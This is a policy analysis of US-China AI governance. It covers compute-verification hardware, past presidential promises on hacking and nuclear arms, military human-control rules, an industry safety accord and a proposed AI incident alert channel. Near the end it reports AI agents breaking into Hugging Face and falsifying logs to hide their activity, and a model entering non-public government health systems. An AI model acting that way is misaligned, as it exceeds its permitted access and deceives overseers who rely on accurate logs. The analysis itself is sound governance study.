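The sensors' margin of error matters a great deal. If 10,000 H100 chips run for 90 days, they provide 900,000 chip-days of computing. With an illustrative error of 10 per cent, inspectors could miss 90,000 chip-days. At 989 trillion operations per second, the speed used earlier for the MIRI treaty draft, that is about 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than seven times the draft's limit of 10²⁴. Baker and colleagues expect these sensors to suit agreements that can tolerate significant errors. Under the MIRI draft, owners would have to switch off any chip if inspectors couldn't get enough assurance about how it was used. Scher and colleagues would enforce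 this rule with further checks.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes don't depend on new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. A government that broke a limit with a project of this size would have to keep many people quiet. Inspectors could offer rewards and anonymous ways to report, and meet staff regularly in person to make it harder for employers to suppress complaints. Interviews might also reveal conflicting accounts. These methods become weaker as AI takes over more of the engineering, because a secret project then needs fewer people. An engineer in either country who told a rival's inspectors about a secret state project would also risk prison.

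Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's permission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from them. But it is hard for them to prove a violation to other countries without revealing how they found it. Satellites could miss a data centre built underground or underwater. But very few companies have built one underwater, so hiring one of those companies would create new witnesses.

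None of these methods is well suited to checking the promise about human control. Most of them examine models, data and code. They can't show whether an officer properly considered an AI system's advice before ordering an attack, though a witness might.

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident of catching large violations, but only after much more research on the devices. In 2024 funders granted $4.1 million for work on one leading type of monitoring hardware, which would buy fewer than 140 H100 chips at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues reported that funders expected to award another $2 million to $10 million for verification and related hardware in 2025. These sums are tiny compared with the cost of the data centres the devices would monitor, which makes the slow progress less surprising.

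### What rivals could work on together

American and Chinese scientists could develop some of these tools jointly, but joint work could also help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) rates four research areas on four such risks. The ratings are expert judgements based on existing research and past cases.

| Area of joint work | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives the rival a chance to do harm |
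|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly contain what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software, which a rival could sabotage or use for its own projects.

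Evaluations, which test what a model can do, carry risks. To find a model's limits, testers try to get the best performance from it, and their techniques can make the model more useful. For example, asking models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons also requires knowledge that neither government wants to hand over.

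Verification is safer because the two sides can agree in advance on the facts they will check. The main danger is that one country might hide a flaw in a jointly built device and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws. They ranked the four areas of cooperation by risk but did not compare their benefits, so the least risky area may not be the one where cooperation would do the most good.

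*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines where the United States and China already agree. The researchers read 44 government and company documents in their original languages, 30 Chinese and 14 American, all collected in April 2024. They sorted 430 passages by risk or policy. Two researchers separately rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, then settled their differences by discussion.

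They found strong overlap on four subjects. Both countries worried about unreliable systems and about users not knowing how a system reached its results. Both also favoured consulting companies and experts and using AI to improve safety. These aims are worthwhile, but a government could pursue all four without restraining any frontier model.

The overlap was moderate on subjects including dangerous capabilities, model evaluations, outside audits and licensing. Even where both countries tested for the same danger, their reasons often differed. A Chinese state-linked institute listed hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. American documents focused more on how much a model would add to an attacker's ability to make a weapon. Overlap was weak on privacy, legal liability, risk assessments and the disclosure of information. The weak overlap on disclosure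 is a bad sign for verification, which starts with developers declaring what they have done.

The American side of the comparison is now dated. Of its 189 passages, 161 came from the executive branch, and it relies heavily on Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since cancelled. Similar language in two countries' documents is also only weak evidence that their governments would accept a common rule.

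Siddiqui and colleagues still recommend that the two governments discuss testing models for abilities that threaten national security, although the other study found that evaluations are among the harder areas for joint work. Officials could agree on which dangers to test for and which results should cause alarm, while each country kept its testing techniques secret.

### Testing institutes and unofficial talks

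The network of national testing institutes that leaders backed in Seoul held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, without China. In a pilot exercise, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1, a model anyone could download, using software from Britain and Singapore. The American and British institutes also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. These exercises gave the institutes practice in working together. But the governments were on good terms, and OpenAI had agreed to provide its model, so the exercises are weak evidence of whether the United States and China would accept each other's results.

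Chinese and Western scientists meet more often in Track II talks, unofficial meetings between experts who may then report to their governments. One series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has produced several joint statements. At Ditchley in England, participants called for coordinated action on AI risks. They later proposed red lines in Beijing against AI systems that copy themselves or deceive regulators, and in Venice they recommended joint research on verification. Because the participants speak for themselves, they can agree on stricter limits than their governments would, but no laboratory has to follow their advice.

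The two countries' scientists also work together outside such meetings. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. But most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author.

### How much can scientists do without permission?

Critics of starting with technical work say scientists will soon reach subjects they aren't allowed to discuss. An American who explained the security of an advanced chip to a Chinese colleague could break export-control law. Researchers already have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists. An inspector also can't enter a foreign data centre without the host government's consent.

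Supporters reply that much of the preparation needs no secrets from the other side. A company can install a network tap in its own data centre and invite hackers to defeat it. If it publishes the design, a Chinese laboratory can run the same trial separately. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot projects of this kind, then having leading security experts try to break the devices, before anyone mass-produces them. Governments could then choose from methods already tried.

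The history of nuclear testing supports both sides. In 1974 Washington and Moscow signed a treaty limiting underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but it did not enter into force until 1990, partly because American officials doubted they could verify it. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged for scientists to place earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. Two years later the two governments measured explosions at each other's sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. The private scientists acted before their own government did, but they needed Moscow's permission to install the sensors.

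Waiting until the checks are complete would be risky, because the most dangerous systems could arrive first and face no limits. Baker and colleagues doubt that any system of checks could keep a given AI ability out of reach indefinitely as training methods and chips improve, but they think verification can buy time to prepare defences. A better approach is to begin with promises that existing methods can check, such as a declaration of each country's largest data centres, and develop the harder checks in the meantime.

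### Bessent's plan to compare tests

The Straits Times reported Bessent's plan for the two countries to exchange testing practices, which combines leaders' talks with technical work. The presidents could use their talks to give experts the permission they lack, and the experts could supply more precise topics for those talks than human control.

The risk depends on what "best practices" includes. Officials could compare when companies must test a model, who sees the results and which results should delay its release. That would be an exchange of protocols, which Bucknall and colleagues consider the safest kind of cooperation. If testers also shared the instructions they use to make a model attack a computer network, they could help the other country build a better cyberweapon.

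Lizzi Lee argues in the DigiChina forum that Beijing has a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication because it worries about its own networks. Beijing also hopes that AI agents will help it leap ahead, so it will probably keep speeding up their development as it writes rules for them. In the same forum, Paul Triolo suggests that Washington consider including China in a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of AI, which would go well beyond comparing procedures.

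Exchanging practices would not verify anything by itself. American officials would learn how Chinese laboratories were supposed to test their models, but they wouldn't know whether a laboratory had run the tests or reported the results honestly. Chinese officials would have the same problem with American laboratories.

The two countries could start by running the same harmless tests on a model that anyone can download, as the network of institutes did. Neither would have to reveal a private model, and any difference in the results would help them find differences in their methods. Testing each other's private models would be much harder. Confidential Computing might eventually allow it, but the two governments would first need chips that both trusted.

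## Do promises between presidents change what states do?

Until monitoring devices are ready, most promises about AI will depend on the word of the leaders who make them. Presidents have made security promises on that basis before. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking. In the autumn of 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced, eight days apart, that they were withdrawing thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. Neither pair signed a treaty or sent inspectors. Behaviour changed in both cases, though in the 2015 case most of the change came before the promise.

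### The hacking promise of 2015

On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed in Washington that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for economic advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying, so a Chinese hacker could still try to steal American military plans without violating it. Obama's director of national intelligence, James Clapper, called himself "somewhat of a skeptic", according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.

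The best public evidence on what followed is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. The company reviewed 72 hacking groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It found 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations and the rest in 25 other countries.

The monthly figures below come from accounts of FireEye's findings in MIT Technology Review, FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) and Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016). FireEye's chart counts active break-ins, so one that lasted six months was probably counted in each of those months.

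| When | Active break-ins in a month | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Just over 70, the peak | Seven months earlier, the security firm Mandiant had exposed a Chinese army hacking unit |
| April 2014 | More than 70 | A month later, US prosecutors charged five Chinese officers |
| Mid-2014 | The decline begins | Xi was centralising control of the army's hackers |
| Summer 2015 | The steepest fall | Washington was preparing sanctions, and Xi was preparing to visit |
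| Early 2016 | No more than ten | The promise was a few months old |
| May 2016 | Fewer than five | The promise was eight months old |

Break-ins fell by more than 90 per cent from their peak, but the decline began over a year before the two presidents made their agreement. FireEye called the agreement "one point amongst dramatic changes". The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline* (2016) took the findings to mean that the agreement had only a small effect. Security executives and government advisers said that China appeared to be abiding by the agreement, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). Both views can be right, since break-ins were already falling and China could have kept its promise with little further change.

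Washington had been increasing the pressure over hacking for some time. In NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*, FireEye's new chief executive, Kevin Mandia, pointed to the embarrassment of the 2013 exposure and to the charges against officers from the same unit. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on foreign hackers. By the end of August newspapers were reporting that his officials had begun preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. A week before Xi arrived, Obama warned that the measures would show the United States was more than "mildly upset".

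Xi also had his own reasons. He was bringing the army's hackers under central command and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private ends, so he probably wanted to stop officers from stealing designs as favours to friendly companies anyway.

The promise may still have had some effect. The steepest fall came while the two governments were preparing for the visit, so counting only what happened after 25 September would miss any effect of the negotiations. But FireEye's figures can't separate that effect from the effects of the charges, the threatened sanctions and Xi's reforms. FireEye also suspected that Beijing might have arranged the last drop before the visit to avoid bad publicity.

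FireEye's count is also incomplete, because the company saw some regions better than others, depending on where it had customers, and would have missed hackers who became stealthier. Thirteen groups stayed active against companies after the promise. One of them gathered data on navigation software at an American technology company, probably to steal it. Armies and businesses both use navigation software, so the operation broke the promise only if the hackers wanted the data for a business. FireEye said such cases are hard to classify without seeing who uses the data.

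In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with working with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from technology companies around the world. Rod Rosenstein, then deputy attorney general, said this violated the 2015 promise. China denied the charges. The prosecutors said one of the hacking campaigns began in 2014, so by their account some of the theft had never stopped. By then the United States had put tariffs on Chinese goods, partly because of stolen technology, so China had less to lose by hacking.

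### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

Bush announced his withdrawals on television on 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow. The United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. Bush had not negotiated this with Gorbachev, but invited him to do the same.

Gorbachev answered on 5 October. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, he promised to eliminate Soviet nuclear shells, mines and tactical missile warheads, and to move the short-range weapons on ships and multipurpose submarines into central storage. Boris Yeltsin repeated and slightly extended the promises for newly independent Russia in January 1992. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* presents the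 exchange as an alternative model of arms control.

The United States withdrew about 1,300 artillery shells, 850 missile warheads and 500 naval weapons. Nobody outside Moscow knew the Soviet total, and estimates ranged from about 15,000 to nearly 22,000 short-range warheads of all kinds. By about May 1992, the weapons stationed in other Soviet republics were back in Russia. In July, Bush announced that the American withdrawals were complete. The whole process took about nine months, while START I, the treaty on long-range weapons, took nine years to negotiate.

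The two governments could move this fast partly because few people were involved. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* describes small teams on both sides and notes that the White House kept even the State Department out until the last moment. Both governments also wanted the result for their own reasons. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and both feared that Moscow would lose control of warheads in the Caucasus and Central Asia. Washington also had little further use for nuclear artillery shells with a range of only a few dozen kilometres, because the countries they could reach were no longer its enemies.

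Neither side had the right to inspect the other. The governments of the other republics could see Soviet troops take the weapons away, but no foreigner could count the warheads Russia later destroyed, and doubts arose about that destruction. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely kept its promises. Russia rejected the charge. American officials have since put Russia's short-range stock at up to 2,000 warheads. That would be a cut of nearly 90 per cent from even the lowest estimate for 1991, although many of the old Soviet warheads would have reached the end of their service life anyway.

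The American promise also had limits. Bush's withdrawal of naval weapons applied only in "normal circumstances", so the United States could put them back in a crisis. Sokov and Potter write that it kept a significant portion of its naval cruise missile warheads in storage until a 2010 review found them redundant. Congress has since funded a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, which would reverse part of what Bush announced.

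### What made those promises easier to keep

Four conditions seem to have helped states keep these promises: a clearly defined act to stop, a way for the other side to notice a breach, consequences for a breach, and a domestic reason to comply. The table applies these conditions to the earlier promises and to the two on military AI.

| Condition | 1991 withdrawals | 2015 hacking promise | 2024 nuclear sentence | 2026 military understanding |
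|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear act to stop | Deploying named types of weapon | Theft for companies, though it looks much like spying | Letting a machine decide on nuclear use | None agreed |
| Would the other side notice? | Withdrawals, partly; destruction, no | Often, though the motive is hard to prove | Probably not, short of a well-placed spy | Rarely, and perhaps only in a war |
| Cost of a breach | The other side could redeploy its own weapons | Sanctions and criminal charges | None stated | None stated |
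| Reason at home | Fear of losing warheads | Xi's drive to control the army's hackers | Leaders want to keep the decision | Mixed, because armies also want speed |

Another promise Xi made on the day of the hacking agreement shows that a state may break its word even when others can easily detect it. Standing beside Obama, he said that China did not intend to militarise the islands it was building in the South China Sea. Satellites could watch every runway, yet by 2018 American officials were reporting Chinese missiles on three of the islands. Washington had threatened no penalty comparable to the sanctions over hacking, and the Chinese navy wanted the bases. Xi had also spoken only of China's intentions, so Beijing could say that he had promised nothing.

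A written promise isn't enough either. According to Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026), the American, Russian and Chinese governments all published similar versions of the declaration on nuclear war that their leaders adopted in Shenzhen. It commits them to a dialogue on nuclear risks but sets no date. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Bush and Gorbachev signed no joint text, but each named the weapons he would remove.

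The two main cases can't prove that these four conditions matter. People remember the 1991 and 2015 promises because something happened afterwards. A fair test would need a list of all such promises, including forgotten ones. Other explanations also fit just as well. One is that the United States was much the stronger party in both cases, and its lead over China in AI may be too small to give it the same leverage.

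### The two promises on military AI

By these standards, Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons should be easy to keep. No leader wants a machine to decide whether to use them, and Xi has spent years tightening his personal control of the army. But neither country is known to have planned to hand that decision to a machine, so there was no practice to stop. In 1991 crews had to unload nuclear weapons from ships, whereas neither army is known to have removed or changed anything after the Lima meeting in 2024.

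The sentence might still affect a later decision. If a general proposed an automatic launch system, a colleague could answer that the president had already ruled it out, though nobody abroad would hear that exchange.

The understanding that Bessent described in November 2026 does not specify a clear act to stop. Read strictly, it could require more of armies than the nuclear sentence does, but both armies have reasons to avoid that reading. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies do. In September the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to the Epoch Times article *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability in the American armed forces have not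 passed.

### What "a human is involved" could mean

Suppose a navy sends 300 drones to destroy the radars and missile launchers on an enemy island. An admiral reads the plan, asks some questions and signs the order. For the next ten hours, software on the drones searches for and identifies targets, and attacks 600 of them. A person approved the operation before it began, but nobody reviews the individual targets, so nobody has a chance to stop the software if it mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher.

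Now suppose the navy requires an officer to confirm each strike. With five officers on duty, each has to judge 120 targets in ten hours, or one every five minutes. That may be long enough to study an image and refuse the strike. If the admiral wants the island's defences destroyed in one hour, each officer has 30 seconds per target and will probably approve whatever the software recommends. The same rule applies in both cases, but the officers' judgement has much less effect in the second. A useful rule would therefore have to require a minimum amount of time and information for each decision, as well as a person to make it.

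The two governments' older positions are compatible with either reading. A 2023 Pentagon directive required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not require a person to approve each strike. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China defined autonomous weapons very narrowly, as weapons that, among other things, cannot be stopped after launch. Under that definition, the drones in the example would not count if the admiral could call them back. Both countries could therefore accept Bessent's sentence without changing these positions.

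An outsider would see very little of the difference. Satellites could show the drones leaving and the damage they did, but not whether five officers were studying the images. The speed of an attack would be one clue, because if all 600 strikes came within ten minutes, each officer would have had five seconds per target. Jamming might provide another, because if the defenders cut every radio link and the drones still found moving vehicles, nobody could have been confirming the strikes. Both clues would come after the attack had started, when a broken promise about AI would matter much less than the attack itself.

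In peacetime, foreign analysts could study training exercises, budgets and the radio links on new drones. They could learn from these what a weapon could do without a person, but not how commanders planned to use it. The navy could also keep records of every approval, but it would have little reason to show them to a rival, who would have little reason to believe them.

Bush and Gorbachev avoided much of this difficulty by promising to move weapons. The two governments could do something similar with AI, for instance by keeping certain armed drones away from a disputed coast. Such a promise would not cover human judgement, but each side could notice when the other broke it.

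### From a president to a company

Limits on frontier models are harder to put into practice than military rules, because a president commands the army but not the country's AI laboratories. According to Frudd, Trump told Fox News after the Shenzhen trip that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He was open to reasonable rules, but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

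Trump has so far relied on the companies' consent. In June 2026 he ordered officials to set up a framework for examining the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reported that developers could choose whether to take part. The government kept the framework confidential. In September a coalition asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders, including Chinese officials, can't tell what the reviewers look for.

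On 29 September, four days after the American fact sheet on Xi's visit, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports.

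The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. At the signing, the vice-president praised the policy of working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government appoints no common auditor and the text sets no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same model. The text does mention that its measures could one day become law, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

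One line of the accord meets the four conditions better than the presidents' understanding on military AI does. The companies promised to ensure that their models don't hack or enter other people's systems in unintended ways. A break-in is a fairly clear act, and the victim may notice it, as Hugging Face did in July. A company whose model breaks into a bank faces lawsuits and lost customers, and it has its own reasons to want obedient software. However, the promise covers accidents and doesn't limit how capable a model may become.

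The companies now have deadlines. Officials met them on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the month, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a process for controlling its models. By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have the board committees review compliance. Anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor if the company announces it. The auditor's findings go to the board, and the published terms don't require the company to show them to the US or Chinese government.

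The accord came seven weeks before Trump announced "joint guardrails", and nothing suggests that a promise to Xi produced it. The accord could still help Trump carry out such a promise, since he could ask the companies that signed it to add a test to their controls. They could refuse, and so could any developer that never signed.

Chinese regulators have more power over companies. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can order it to suspend the service. They have also shown that they will stop a large technology company at short notice. In November 2020 they halted what would have been the world's largest share offering, by the payments company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin.

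But Chinese regulators have used these powers mainly to control the content that models produce. A 2024 technical standard directs companies to test a model with at least 2,000 questions, many of them about politically forbidden content, discrimination and privacy. The 2023 rules don't apply to a model that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China. A company could therefore train a model that was very good at breaking into power grids and use it internally without registering it under those rules. To carry out a promise about dangerous abilities, officials would have to write new tests and apply them before release.

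Xi could make Chinese laboratories hold back in less time than Trump would need to get a law through Congress, and Xi wouldn't have to publish the order. American officials might then have only a late model release to suggest that the laboratories were holding back, and a shortage of chips could just as easily have caused the delay.

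## Would an alert channel work in an AI emergency?

A government gives up less by joining an alert channel than by limiting its AI laboratories, because officials can pass on a warning without slowing anyone's research. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel, but by early December neither had announced that it was working. Whether it would help in an emergency depends partly on details the two governments have not published and partly on whether Chinese officials would answer, which they did not do in several past crises.

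### What the governments have said about it

Each government announced the channel in one sentence and gave no details. China's sentence appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), between the parts on drug cooperation and the loan of two pandas to Atlanta's zoo.

Bessent has given a few more details, but they are inconsistent. His September proposal covered any AI incident that could affect national security. In November he described a direct way for either government to quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The second description would not cover an attack by an unknown AI system, though the country under attack might have the most reason to use the channel.

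EconoTimes found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. The only guide to timing is the word "swiftly". Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an incident means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Each would involve different officials, since a central banker could explain a market crash but would be little help during an attack on a power grid.

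The two governments also assign AI to different offices. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* explains that AI is a formal responsibility of the foreign ministry's arms control department in Beijing, while in Washington it is spread across the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. Yet Bessent and He Lifeng, who lead the AI dialogue, handle finance and trade. Xinhua lists a planned military memorandum on crisis communication separately from the channel. A warning could therefore reach a trade official while the officers deciding how to respond to an attack did not know about it.

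### Hotlines that governments used

The first hotline was set up because messages had been dangerously slow during the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, the US government needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct link the following June and opened it at the end of August 1963. It carried text over teleprinters, not voice, so both sides had a written record and translators had time to work. Operators tested it every hour.

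The link had its first serious test during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages in six days. One of Johnson's messages was close to what an AI alert would have to be. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Johnson told Kosygin that Israel had apparently attacked by mistake and that the aircraft were only going to investigate, so Moscow did not have to guess their purpose. He asked Kosygin to inform the others concerned, and Kosygin passed the message to Egypt.

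The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, which opened the next spring. Their duty officers exchange routine notices that agreements require, such as advance warning of a missile test. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the centres exchanged more than 25,000 notices. Russia stopped sending most of these when it suspended the treaty in 2023, but said it would continue to announce missile launches under an older agreement.

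In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. Barack Obama's administration used this arrangement in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American presidential election. The message arrived, and Russia continued to deny interfering.

### Calls that China did not take

The American and Chinese presidents have had a direct line since 1998, and their defence ministries since 2008. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations for the new channel, lists times when these contacts failed. Calls went unanswered after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China did not use the defence line during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or after the United States shot down a Chinese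 balloon in 2023. A call on that line also requires 48 hours' notice.

China's defence ministry said in February 2023 that it had declined a call because the United States had acted irresponsibly in attacking the balloon and had not created a suitable atmosphere for talks. Beijing had also listed its cancellation of military talks in 2022 among its countermeasures to Pelosi's visit. The talks on safety at sea did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

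The two governments disagree about what such contacts are for. American officials want a line that stays open when relations are bad, because they need it most then. Chinese officials have often treated military contact as something to withdraw when they object to American conduct. Some Chinese analysts also fear that a reliable crisis line would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast.

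Chinese officials may also not be allowed to say anything. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times' report on the experts' proposals, argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which she thinks can take days or longer. An officer who picked up the phone before then would be risking his career.

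The channels to Moscow avoided much of this trouble. Receiving a message was somebody's routine job, and because the messages were in writing, an official could accept one without answering an accusation on the spot. Kosygin and Johnson were also discussing a war between other countries, whereas in 2001 and 2023 China said it was the injured party. Taking the call might have looked like accepting the American version of events.

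China had closed its military line, but it kept talking through diplomats. The two countries negotiated the release of the surveillance plane's crew, who went home after eleven days. In 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken met Wang Yi in Munich two weeks after the balloon was shot down.

This history suggests that an AI channel would work best when the sender is admitting a fault. A Chinese official would have less reason to refuse a message if Washington began by saying that an American system had gone wrong, and would be much more likely to stay silent if Washington asked whether a Chinese system was attacking the United States.

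### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

The dates of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face can be used to test how an alert channel would work. Suppose the OpenAI agents that attacked the platform had also entered the computers of a Chinese cloud company and a Chinese port, though nothing suggests that they did. OpenAI's technical report, published that August, dates the real attack to 11–13 July.

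| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could have sent a message | What it could have said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents broke in | Beijing, if the Chinese victims noticed | We are under attack from American computers. Is it you? |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Washington, if it saw a connection | An American company has been hit too, and we don't know by whom |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them | Washington, once OpenAI had told it | This was probably a company's test, and no official ordered it |
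| 26 August | OpenAI and two research organisations, METR and Redwood, published their findings | Either government | Here is a full account of what the agents did |

OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after it began. Until then, nobody in Washington could have sent an accurate explanation, however good the channel was. The agents had falsified logs to hide what they were doing, which probably made the attack harder to investigate.

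In those nine days, the most useful message would have been a question from Beijing about whether the United States was behind the attack. American officials could have checked with their own military and intelligence hackers and replied within hours that they were not responsible. Beijing would have had reason to doubt the answer. But Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July would have supported it a little, since an American government operation against China would probably not have attacked an American company as well. The existing defence line would have been too slow even for this exchange. If Beijing had asked for a call on the morning of 11 July, the two sides would have spoken on 13 July, as the attack was ending.

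The channel could have been much more useful after 20 July. By then, Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to American computers, and their government might have been considering retaliation. Washington could have named the company, given the dates, described how to recognise the agents' activity and offered a technical contact. It could have done this without knowing why the agents had behaved as they did, which outside investigators did not describe until late August.

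A victim may also notice an intrusion before the company responsible does. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Australia is an American ally, but if a model had entered China's health system and Beijing had noticed before the company did, Chinese officials might have spent weeks investigating what they took to be an American attack while no American official knew of the intrusion.

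Some experts worry that an emergency could leave no time to send a message. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. Automated defences could also respond to each other before anyone understood what had started the exchange. Governments would need to have safeguards in place beforehand, such as a rule that software may not retaliate by itself.

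### Why AI alerts are harder than missile notices

A government knows about its missile tests in advance because its own forces carry them out, but a company is usually the first to learn of a problem with AI. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the lack of private-sector involvement as one reason to doubt that the system would be effective. Neither government has announced a requirement for companies to report to whoever runs the channel.

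Existing reporting laws only partly fill the gap. California gives developers of frontier models 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. If the 15-day limit had applied to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to report it, and the report would have gone to a state government, which does not conduct American foreign policy. Since November 2025 China has required most network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. But the rule covers harm to an operator's own network, so it might not apply to a Chinese laboratory whose agents had attacked another organisation's network.

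The company may not know the cause either. An agent that breaks into a port could have malfunctioned, a criminal could have stolen or hijacked it, or a government could have sent it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' preview of the Shenzhen talks, thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

A government also can't use an alert channel to warn of something it hasn't noticed. In the American military's near miss with a Chinese cargo ship, the officers did not know they had an AI incident until an analyst caught the chatbot's mistake. The near miss is therefore a weaker reason to have such a channel than Hürriyet's *Yapay zekâya kırmızı telefon* suggests.

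A detailed warning can also help a rival. The sender may have to describe the software flaw the agents used so that the other side can look for them on its own networks. The receiver could then use the flaw to attack someone else until companies have fixed it. American officials would especially worry about this because Chinese rules have required companies since 2021 to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and some American analysts suspect that the information reaches state hackers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited technical information without sensitive details. That would be safer for the sender, but less useful to a company trying to remove an agent from its servers.

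A government could also lie. If American hackers were caught inside a Chinese power grid, Washington could blame a rogue AI agent and use the channel to ask for patience. The possibility of such lies makes honest messages less credible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 200 intrusions into Chinese systems, of which 100 are American accidents and 100 are American attacks. Washington truthfully reports 95 of the accidents and falsely reports 60 of the attacks as accidents. Of the 155 messages Beijing receives, 95, or 61 per cent, are true. A message therefore raises Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50 to 61 per cent.

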